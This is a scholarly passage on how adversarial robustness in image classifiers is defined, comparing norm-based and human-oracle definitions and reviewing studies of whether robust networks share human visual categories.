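### When the data are too clean

Methods that rely on the distance between classes assume that the dataset shows where labels change. But most datasets consist of clear examples and leave out the odd cases in between.

On MNIST, for example, every ℓ∞ Voronoi cell contains all changes of up to about 0.37, half the smallest distance between training images of different classes. But people gave a different label to some of the hand-edited digits at a radius of 0.3 and to most at 0.4. The Voronoi network's high accuracy at 0.4 may therefore come partly from ignoring changes that would lead people to label a digit differently.

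A simplified version of Tramèr and colleagues' example of overly robust features shows how this happens. Suppose the true label is the sign of x1, and every training point is at either (0.5, 1) or (−0.5, −1). Moving the first point to (−0.1, 1) reverses its true label. In ℓ∞, the new point is 0.6 from the original and 2 from the other class, so it is still inside the original point's cell. One unusual training example at (−0.5, 1), labelled −1, would exclude it, because the new point is only 0.4 from that example.

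More data from the same source would not help if the source never produces such examples. The regions defined by Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri have this weakness even with unlimited data, because inputs that never occur get the label of the nearest inputs that do. Muthukumar and colleagues have the same problem when they choose β. They expect that β = 1 would allow images that already show the other class, and they call ½ a heuristic. Few datasets contain the intermediate images that could confirm this choice.

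Wrong labels cause the opposite error. If someone added the deliberately mislabelled images that Ilyas and colleagues made to CIFAR-10, a photograph of a dog could have an almost identical copy labelled "frog" at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 or less. The photograph's ℓ2 cell would then extend at most 0.25 toward the copy.

Learning a perturbation set from data doesn't require measuring the distance between classes, but someone has to decide which of the example changes are harmless. Wong and Kolter accepted fog, frost and snow at the highest strength. But Muthukumar and colleagues found that weather corruptions of that strength tend to remove most of the signal from ImageNet photographs.

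## Defining robustness by what people would call the image

Norms, perceptual distances and regions drawn around training data are all proxies for a simpler rule: an adversary may change anything about an image as long as people would still give it the same label. This rule can define robustness directly, without a norm or a radius. Tramèr and colleagues describe a similar goal for robust classification, in which a classifier agrees with the labelling oracle O on every input that O can assign to a class, including inputs that never occur in the data.

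### What the definition demands

For features, the rule supplies a new perturbation set for the definition by Ilyas and colleagues. A feature f is robust if

E[ inf over x′ with O(x′) = y of y·f(x′) ] > 0,

where y is the label of the original image. This works well on the earlier example of an overly robust feature, where the true label was the sign of x1, and x2 matched it only because of how people had collected the data. An adversary can reverse x2 without touching x1, so x2 is non-robust. No change that keeps the true label can reverse the sign of x1, so that feature is robust. The usual definition gave the opposite answers.

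The definition is also very strict. Because the size of a change is unlimited, the adversary can swap a photograph of a cat for any other image that people would call a cat, so the original photograph makes no difference. If cats are labelled +1, dogs are labelled −1 and both are equally common, the worst-case usefulness of f is

½ · (lowest f on any image of a cat) − ½ · (highest f on any image of a dog).

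This is positive only if every cat scores higher than every dog, so a feature counts as robust only if a single threshold on f would sort all the images correctly. Pointed ears are good evidence of a cat, but a hat can hide a cat's ears and some dogs have pointed ears too. Pointed ears are therefore a non-robust feature by this definition, and so is almost anything else people might say they use to recognise a cat.

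### A contest without a norm

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that applies the same idea to whole classifiers. An unrestricted adversarial example is any image that people can label without doubt and that a model confidently gets wrong. It does not have to be close to an existing photograph.

In the contest, a model labels each image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers may submit any image, and they win with a single one that all the human judges consider unambiguously a bird but the model labels "bicycle", or the other way round. To stop models from always abstaining, the rules require correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs. The main prize goes to the first model that remains unbroken for 90 days.

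Brown and colleagues also estimated how much of the space of images an ℓ∞ threat model covers. They put at most one in 10^4494 images within 16/255 of an ImageNet test photograph, though their formula gives about one in 10^47,354. The share is tiny either way, but nearly all the other images are meaningless noise, so it doesn't measure how many recognisable images the threat model leaves out.

The contest needs strict rules to use people as an oracle. At least three judges look at each image, and it counts only if all of them answer "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other, and are confident that no other judge would disagree. The object must fill at least half of the image, with no part hidden or cut off, and it must be a real bird or bicycle, not a toy or a painting. Contestants can appeal to a review board. The judges' answers are reliable largely because the rules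 exclude images that people might label differently.

### The main argument against the definition

A contest needs people to judge only the images that attackers submit. Adversarial training needs far more judgements. Ten attack steps on each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, repeated for 100 rounds of training, would take 50 million. The main argument against the oracle definition starts from this problem:

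1. To train or test a model against every change that keeps the label, researchers need an automatic way to recognise such changes.
2. The usual way is to compute a distance and allow every change below some size. This gives the right set only if images with the same label are always closer together than images with different labels.
3. A distance with that property would solve the classification task.
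4. Nobody has a perfect solution to the task, and anyone who had one would not need robust features to build a classifier.

It follows that nobody can construct the distance, so the definition cannot guide training.

Tramèr and colleagues prove the third premise as their Lemma 4. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for any input x with label y, any x₁ that also has label y and any x₂ that does not,

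dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

Suppose we have an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class. We can classify a new image q by copying the label of the closest example. If q is a cat, only the cat example shares its label, so by the definition of alignment the cat example is the closest and q is labelled "cat". The same reasoning works for every class, so this nearest-neighbour classifier is always right on images that people can label.

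Conversely, a perfect classifier defines an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not. Finding an aligned distance is therefore exactly as hard as solving the task.

### How much the lemma rules out

The proof is correct, but a set can be well defined even if nobody can compute it. For example, the shortest route through a thousand cities exists whether or not anyone has found it. We can sometimes classify a feature without knowing the whole set. To show that pointed ears are non-robust, we only need one cat and one dog that people label confidently and that the feature ranks in the wrong order. Showing that a feature is robust is much harder, because however many images we check, there could be a counterexample among the rest.

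The second premise is also open to doubt, because researchers can describe some harmless changes without using a distance. Small rotations, for instance, keep the label of most photographs, and a generative model can learn from examples what fog looks like. A set of changes described this way leaves out many harmless ones, but a feature that fails within it is also non-robust under the oracle definition.

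Alignment is also so demanding that no norm can meet it. If a cat turns into a dog in tiny steps, the last image that people call a cat is almost identical to the next one. An aligned distance would have to place that last cat image further from the next image than from any other picture of a cat, whatever its pose, colour or background. Even a perfect measure of how different two images look to people would fail, because a tabby on a sofa looks more like a small dog on the same sofa than like a white cat on a roof at night.

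A distance that is usually right would be easier to build. Suppose that, for a random new image, each wrong class's example has at most a 1% chance of being closer than the right class's example. With ten classes, the nearest-neighbour classifier makes mistakes on at most 9% of images. Ordinary networks already have a lower error rate than that on CIFAR-10. But an adversary looks for the exceptions, and a distance computed by a network has its own adversarial examples, as the attacks on LPIPS and DreamSim showed. The lemma therefore allows approximate distances, but they are only useful against an adversary if they fail rarely under attack as well as on average.

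### Asking the oracle only about nearby images

A more modest definition keeps the norm and uses the oracle to exclude changes that alter the label. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) count a perturbation as adversarial only if its size is at most ε, the classifier labels the original image correctly and the altered one incorrectly, and a reference classifier g gives both images the same label. For images, g is human vision. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) has a similar definition, with an extra label for inputs that belong to no relevant class.

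With this change, accuracy and robustness no longer conflict in principle. Suggala and colleagues prove that if people's labels match the Bayes classifier, the classifier that minimizes any weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial error is also a Bayes classifier. This holds because the reference classifier g has the lowest possible ordinary error, and its adversarial error is zero because a change that keeps g's answer cannot make g wrong.

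Even with the theorem, ordinary photographs may not be enough to learn g. The Bayes classifier depends only on inputs that occur in the data, and adversarially altered images usually don't. Two classifiers that agree on every natural photograph can still disagree on every altered one. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* distinguishes the human reference from the Bayes classifier partly for this reason, since people can still label a slightly altered panda.

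There is also a choice about what to do with a change that alters the true label. Researchers can forbid it, as Suggala and colleagues do, or allow it and ask the oracle for the new label. In the example with x1 and x2, this choice affects the classification at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.6:

| Changes that alter the true label | Sign of x1 | Sign of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed, with the old label kept | Non-robust | Robust |
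| Forbidden | Robust | Robust |
| Allowed, with a new label from the oracle | Robust | Non-robust |

Relabelling corrects the results for both x1 and x2. Forbidding these changes corrects only the result for x1, because a change of 0.6 is too small to reverse x2.

Both versions still need a norm and a radius, but too large a radius does less harm because it no longer rewards a classifier for ignoring changes that people consider important. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, still makes the norm and radius part of the robustness specification. It says the norms it discusses are imperfect models of human perception but have the advantage of being mathematically explicit.

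### Four hard cases

Suppose a distant bird covers 4 by 4 pixels of a colour photograph, or 48 values, and differs from the sky by 0.4 in each. Painting over the bird with sky changes the image by 2.8 in ℓ2 norm, which is within the radius of 3 that Ilyas and colleagues used for ImageNet photographs. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this problem affects any dataset with small objects. The oracle definition correctly excludes the change. But a feature that tracks the bird must then respond strongly to 48 of the image's 150,528 values, so "robust" no longer means "insensitive to small changes".

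Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, a change of at most 20 in ℓ1 and 4.5 in ℓ2. Rotating the bar from the earlier example by 15 degrees keeps its label but is a larger change, 49 in ℓ1 and 6.5 in ℓ2. Any radius in either norm that allows the rotation therefore also allows the change from 3 to 5. Defining robustness by the oracle's label has the clear advantage of allowing only the rotation.

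Suppose a faint texture that people cannot see appears in every natural photograph of a cat and in none of a dog. An adversary can erase it and people will still answer "cat", so the oracle definition classifies it as non-robust. That is sensible for a system that has to withstand tampering. But for someone sorting untouched photographs from a wildlife camera, it would mean rejecting a perfect predictor because of images that will never occur. This happens because the definition gives every recognisable image the same importance, however unlikely it is.

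The definition places no requirement on images that people cannot label, for which the oracle answers ⊥. Networks still assign these images a class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started with random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned more than 90% confidence to a chosen class. For an ordinary network, and even for one with 43% robust accuracy, the results still looked like noise to people. A network could therefore meet the oracle definition perfectly and still classify noise as a cat with high confidence. Treating ⊥ as another class would close this gap, but a robust feature would then have to separate cats from everything that is not recognisably a cat.

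People disagree about images that fall between clear and noise. The people who labelled digits for Tramèr and colleagues were unanimous on 98 of 100 unaltered digits. Of the 100 digits altered by the automated ℓ0 attack, 55 got a new label and 34 kept the original one under the 70% rule. That leaves 11 without a clear answer, although the paper puts the number at 18. A unanimity rule, like the one in the bird-or-bicycle contest, could only raise the number. People therefore agree least on altered images, which are the ones the definition needs them to label.

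*Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) made large visual changes to images and let labellers answer that it was unclear what an image showed. It concludes that the only ways to avoid label errors completely are to use human labellers or to allow only changes that cannot affect the class, which would be very limiting.

### Whose answer counts

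The oracle's answer depends on the question. A painted wooden duck is a bird if the question is what the object depicts, but not if the question is whether it is alive. The contest's instructions had to specify which question was meant.

People's labels can also depend on how long they look at the image. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) studied perturbations that mislead people who have only a short time to look. If people's answers defined the true label, nobody could be fooled, because a changed answer would be a new label. The study avoids this problem by keeping the original image's label and assuming that its perturbations are too small to change the true class. The oracle definition can avoid it by giving its judges unlimited time. People with less time can then be wrong, though answers given with unlimited time are still correct by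 definition.

Labels also vary between places and periods. In much of Europe, people write the digit 1 with a long upstroke, which many Americans would read as a 7. For a German panel, lengthening the upstroke keeps the label, so the definition allows an adversary to do it, and a feature that measures upstroke length is non-robust. The same change can alter the label for an American panel, in which case the definition forbids it. Most people today would call a flat slab of black glass a telephone, but few would have in 1990.

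The definition is still usable if researchers specify the judges, the question and the viewing conditions, because each image then has an answer, or at least a distribution of answers. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the panel specifies the domain of changes, as a norm and radius did before. The classification still depends on a choice, but the choice is now about what the classifier is for, and that choice is easier to justify than a radius of 8/255.

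The definition also assumes that the label depends only on the image. In some medical datasets, the label comes from a biopsy or a later diagnosis. Editing a scan does not change the patient's disease, so every edit would preserve the label, even replacing the scan with a healthy person's. No feature could then be robust. To avoid this, researchers would have to use a doctor's reading of the scan as the oracle, even where a model can predict the disease better than the doctor.

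### Human perception or distribution shift

Robustness to distribution shift matters as well as robustness to an adversary. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. Two researchers who commented on the 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues wanted the field to study it. They saw non-robust features as one case of a wider problem, in which models rely on superficial patterns that may not hold elsewhere. This broader use of "robustness" has since become common. Hornischer writes that robustness in AI usually refers to immunity to such shifts, as when a model trained on patients from a few hospitals has to work in many.

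In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues agreed that a broader notion of robustness is needed, but said that their own work was about "human-alignment" and showed that models rely on patterns people cannot perceive. They argued that their case would be stronger if there were other families of useful but incomprehensible features.

The two sides were concerned with different features. Elsewhere in the same reply, Engstrom and colleagues describe a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs. People can see a green background, but it can easily fail as a feature on new data. The table compares the green background with an invisible texture that appears in every natural photograph of a frog.

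| Feature | Small pixel changes | Any change that keeps people's label | New natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green background | Robust | Non-robust | Fails if the frogs are on sand |
| Invisible texture | Non-robust | Non-robust | Reliable |

The oracle definition rejects both features, so it covers both concerns. But it is stricter than robustness to distribution shift, which depends on how well a feature works on average in some new setting. A feature can do well in every hospital in a country and still fail on one image that an adversary designed. Robustness to shift also requires someone to decide which new settings count, much like choosing Δ.

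### Real patterns and artefacts

Under the oracle definition, a feature that people cannot see is non-robust, whether it is noise or a real property of the object. Human judgement deserves some trust, since evolution favoured ancestors who noticed the features that mattered for survival, but people still miss some real properties. Many birds, for example, have four types of colour-detecting cell and can see real differences in plumage that most people cannot. A classifier that used those differences would not be making a mistake.

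Some of the invisible features that networks use may instead be what philosophers of science call artefacts, regular patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument (here, the network) and the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, although the horn itself does not change. A listener who doesn't know about this Doppler effect will wrongly conclude that the horn changed, while a weather radar uses the same effect to measure how fast rain is moving. Artefacts can therefore be useful for prediction, but it is risky to rely on them without knowing where they come from.

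Scientists often test for artefacts by checking whether different methods find the same pattern. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) in effect did this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. Using the method of Ilyas and colleagues, they built a robust set of images from an adversarially trained network and a non-robust set from an ordinary one. They then trained new networks on each set, both with supervised learning, which uses labels, and with methods that do not, and tested how well a linear classifier could use what the networks had learned. The table shows the accuracy for Tiny-ImageNet as a share of the accuracy the same method achieved with natural images.

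| Training method | Robust set | Non-robust set |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Diffusion model | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Contrastive learning (matching altered copies of an image) | 0.78 | 0.07 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and are not really useful. The results do suggest that these features depend heavily on the training method, as artefacts would, but a real pattern could also fail this test. Diffusion models learn to restore images and contrastive models learn to match them, and a faint detail that mainly helps predict a label is of little use for either task. Both image sets also came from supervised networks, which may have favoured supervised learning in the comparison.

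The networks trained on the robust set were not reliably robust either. With the other training methods, they had little resistance to strong attacks. This suggests that a feature one network uses robustly may not stay robust when another network learns it.

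## Whether robust models share human categories

Collecting people's answers at every training step is too slow and expensive, so most researchers still define robustness with a norm. This choice would matter little if the features that survive small ℓp changes were also the ones people use. Ilyas and colleagues suggested such a link when they described non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans".

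If brittle features are always incomprehensible, then a feature must be robust to be human-like, but it doesn't follow that every robust feature is human-like. The red and green tints in Moayeri and colleagues' experiment were robust, but people wouldn't use a tint to tell a cat from a truck.

### Matching one photograph to another

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, gave early evidence that robust networks respond to features people recognise. They compared an ordinary network with one trained against ℓ2 attacks. Let R(x) be the activations in a network's last internal layer. Starting from a photograph x₁, they looked for a change δ that would make the network respond as it does to a different photograph, x₂, by minimising

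‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂.

With the ordinary network, the result usually still looked like x₁, but with the robust network it looked like x₂, even when x₂ showed a kind of object absent from the training data. Engstrom and colleagues had to allow changes much larger than the training radius to bring the robust network's response close to its target. Training against small changes had therefore affected how the network responded to large ones.

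They attributed this to the choice of Δ. If a network learns to ignore changes that people also ignore, it should come to use similar features. However, they judged the images by eye and ran no experiment with other viewers.

### Images that networks recognise and people do not

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested a similar idea on people. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural one. The researchers made each metamer by adjusting random noise until its activations in a chosen layer matched those of the natural image. All later layers then matched too, so the network gave both images the same label.

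People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Their accuracy fell to near chance on metamers matched to the last layers of ten networks without adversarial training. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, while training on random noise of the same size did not. But people still often failed to recognise late-layer metamers from the adversarially trained networks.

More robustness did not reliably make the metamers more recognisable. Across 26 networks, robustness and recognisability correlated at 0.73, but this came mostly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

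This is possible because robustness and recognisable metamers are different requirements. A network is robust on a photograph of a cat if it answers "cat" for every image that people cannot tell apart from the photograph. Its metamers are recognisable if people answer "cat" for every image that produces the same activations as the photograph. A network that produced the same activations for every image and always answered "cat" would be perfectly robust on cats, but its metamers would include pure noise.

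Feather and colleagues also trained speech-recognition networks against perturbations of either the sound wave or a simulation of the ear's response to it. Training against perturbations of the simulated response produced metamers that people recognised more often. The choice of Δ can therefore affect how human-like a network becomes, although the experiment did not establish that the two sets of perturbations were equally large.

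### Where robust networks disagree

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for images that robust networks classify differently and asked people to decide between the classifications. They used two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-L), all trained on ImageNet against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255.

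Each image involved two networks and two classes, such as lion and race car. A search program adjusted the inputs to BigGAN, an image generator, until one network confidently classified the image as a lion and the other as a race car. The program needed only the networks' outputs, so gradient masking could not interfere. Six pairs of networks, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images per combination gave 1,008 images.

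Sixty people each judged 168 images without a time limit, and ten people judged each image. They chose between the two labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table compares people's answers with each network's answers on the images made to target that network.

| Network | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
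| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |

People mostly agreed with one another. Each person's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine viewers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Their agreement with the networks stayed near 50%, even on images that all ten people labelled the same way and on answers they said they were certain of.

The average is 50% by design, because the two networks behind each image always give opposite answers and every human answer matches exactly one of them. The individual networks' scores are more informative, and none was much higher than the rest. In simulations where one network's preferences determined people's answers, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9% on its own images. None of the four networks scored nearly that high with real human answers, so none of them shares people's categories.

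Networks that played no part in creating an image give a better idea of how often robust networks and people agree. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 more networks from the RobustBench leaderboard on all 1,008 images:

| Pair compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 81.3% |
| A person and a network | 67.3% |
| Two networks | 67.2% |

The networks agreed with one another no more than they agreed with people. Although they were trained against the same norm and radius, they did not learn the same categories as one another or as people. These images came from a search for disagreements, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary photographs.

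Among the 17 networks, robust accuracy did not correlate significantly with agreement, though a sample this small could miss a weak relationship. The two convolutional networks from the first table showed a slight resemblance to people on a measure that also took confidence into account, but the two transformers did not.

All 21 networks came from work on ℓ∞ robustness at 4/255, so the results may not apply to ℓ2 training, other radii or perceptual distances. The study included no ordinary networks for comparison, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training improved agreement with people. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which it apparently did, since people tended to side with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

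Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only near the training photographs, and the generated images did not have to be near any photograph. The disagreements therefore don't mean that the networks failed at what they were trained to do. Away from those photographs, whether a network agrees with people depends on what else it has learned.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues measured how much of that space a network assigns to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network places in that class with a probability above 0.9. They sampled this set using the search from random noise described earlier.

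They describe the samples with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in any other have a ratio of 10. If the variance is 9 in one direction and 1 in each of the other nine, the ratio is 18²/90 = 3.6.

| Images of one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio |
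|---|---|
| Photographs | about 10 |
| Samples from an ordinary network | about 3,060 |
| Samples from a network with 43% robust accuracy | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 on average |

The ratio can be at most 3,072, the number of values in an image. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, and ImageNet networks followed the same pattern. The few samples that people could recognise came from highly robust networks and from the classes with the lowest ratios. For example, a network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, with ratios between 80 and 140.

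Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and photographs "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They propose that it causes adversarial examples, because if a network's "cat" images fill most of the space, every picture of a dog is close to one of them. In their simplified model, the manifold is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, and the squared ℓ2 distance from a random image to the ellipsoid includes a term equal to (D − d)/6. For CIFAR-10, this term falls from about 509 when d is 20 to 2 when d is 3,060.

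The ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over the manifold's directions, rather than its dimension in the usual sense. The manifold extends in all 3,072 directions for every network, robust or not, because any sufficiently small change to an image in it keeps the probability above 0.9.

The sampling method also creates part of the correlation with robustness. For an ordinary network, a tiny change to the starting noise reaches 0.9, so the samples are almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a ratio of about 3,063, nearly the same as the ordinary network's. For a robust network, the search has to change the noise much more, and the samples take on more structure. The ratio therefore partly reflects how easily small changes alter the network's output, which is close to what robust accuracy measures.

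Photographs also represent human categories imperfectly, because people recognise cats in cartoons and noisy pictures too. But even the most robust networks confidently assign classes to images in which people see only noise. Along with the results from metamers and generated images, this is strong evidence that robustness under a norm is not enough to give a network human categories.

### Scores for similarity to human vision

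Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared the robustness of 118 networks with their scores on 106 existing benchmarks. Neural benchmarks compare a network's activations with recordings from the visual areas of primate brains. Behavioural benchmarks compare its answers with people's. Engineering benchmarks measure accuracy on difficult images, such as those with low contrast. The attacks used ℓ∞ radii of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, all much smaller than usual, so that the networks' robustness scores would spread out.

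Average benchmark scores predicted robustness poorly. Neural scores explained at most 13% of the differences in robust accuracy, and engineering scores at most 27%. Behavioural scores explained 7.1% at the smallest radius and had no significant relationship with robustness at the two larger radii.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better. Robust networks tended to score well on tests that compare their activations with the responses of two early visual areas, V1 and V2, to textures. They also tended to score well on cue-conflict tests, which use images such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Hoak and colleagues conclude that the best predictors measure a preference for texture over shape. But by their own description, "cat" is the correct answer on the cue-conflict tests, so robust networks tended to prefer shape, as people do.

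On many behavioural benchmarks, networks whose answers were more like people's tended to have lower robust accuracy at the two larger radii. This may be because none of these benchmarks uses images designed to fool the network, so a network can score well using fragile features.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) illustrates this with networks that predict brain activity. Ordinary networks accurately predicted people's responses to unaltered pictures, but their predictions changed sharply under even the smallest perturbations tested. Robust networks' predictions were considerably more stable.

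### Perturbations that influence people

Perturbations made to fool networks can also mislead people, which suggests that non-robust features are not completely incomprehensible to humans. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* tested 38 people, who saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations came from ten convolutional networks and had an ℓ∞ size of 32/255. As a control, the researchers flipped some perturbations upside down before adding them, which kept their strength but broke their connection with the picture. People made more mistakes with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones.

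In another condition, neither answer choice was correct. For example, people had to choose between cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog. People chose the class the perturbation targeted more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than make pictures harder to see.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman et al., 2023) found a weaker effect with unlimited viewing time and perturbations as small as 2/255. In one experiment, people saw two copies of a picture, each altered towards a different class, and chose which looked more like one of those classes. For example, they might see two copies of an omelette and choose which looked more like a cat. At 2/255, they picked the copy altered towards the named class 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network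 that was not used to make the perturbations picked that copy 85.3% of the time.

People made few mistakes when asked to name the altered pictures, even at 16/255, but perturbations of only 2/255 were enough to influence their choices in a different task. A boundary based on human perception therefore depends on the task used to set it.

Evidence from more obvious alterations is mixed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could often predict which label a network would give to images designed to fool it, including patterns like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to people making educated guesses from colour and other superficial features when they had only a few labels to choose from. With better controls, agreement fell to near chance. Veerabadran and colleagues' comparison is harder to explain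 this way, because both copies showed the same picture and people's choices changed with the question.

Robust networks can also help an attacker change what people see. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) estimates that random changes of ℓ2 size up to 30 rarely affect which object people report. Within that limit, perturbations designed with robust networks could strongly disrupt people's answers or steer them towards a chosen class, so robust networks must share some features with people. As with the goldfinch and the pineapple, a radius within which random noise rarely changes the answer can be far too large when an adversary chooses the perturbation.

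A classifier that always agrees with people must be robust at a small enough radius, because changes that small don't alter people's answers. But the individual features people use don't all have to be robust. If a cat's whiskers differ from the fur behind them by 0.03 in brightness, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can erase them, so a feature that detects these whiskers is non-robust. People would still recognise the cat from its ears, eyes and outline.

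Springer and colleagues suggest that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that seem meaningless on their own but are linked to the larger patterns behind robust features, while others respond to dataset artefacts with no such link. A perturbation can look like noise in either case, so its appearance doesn't show whether the feature it exploits has anything to do with the object.
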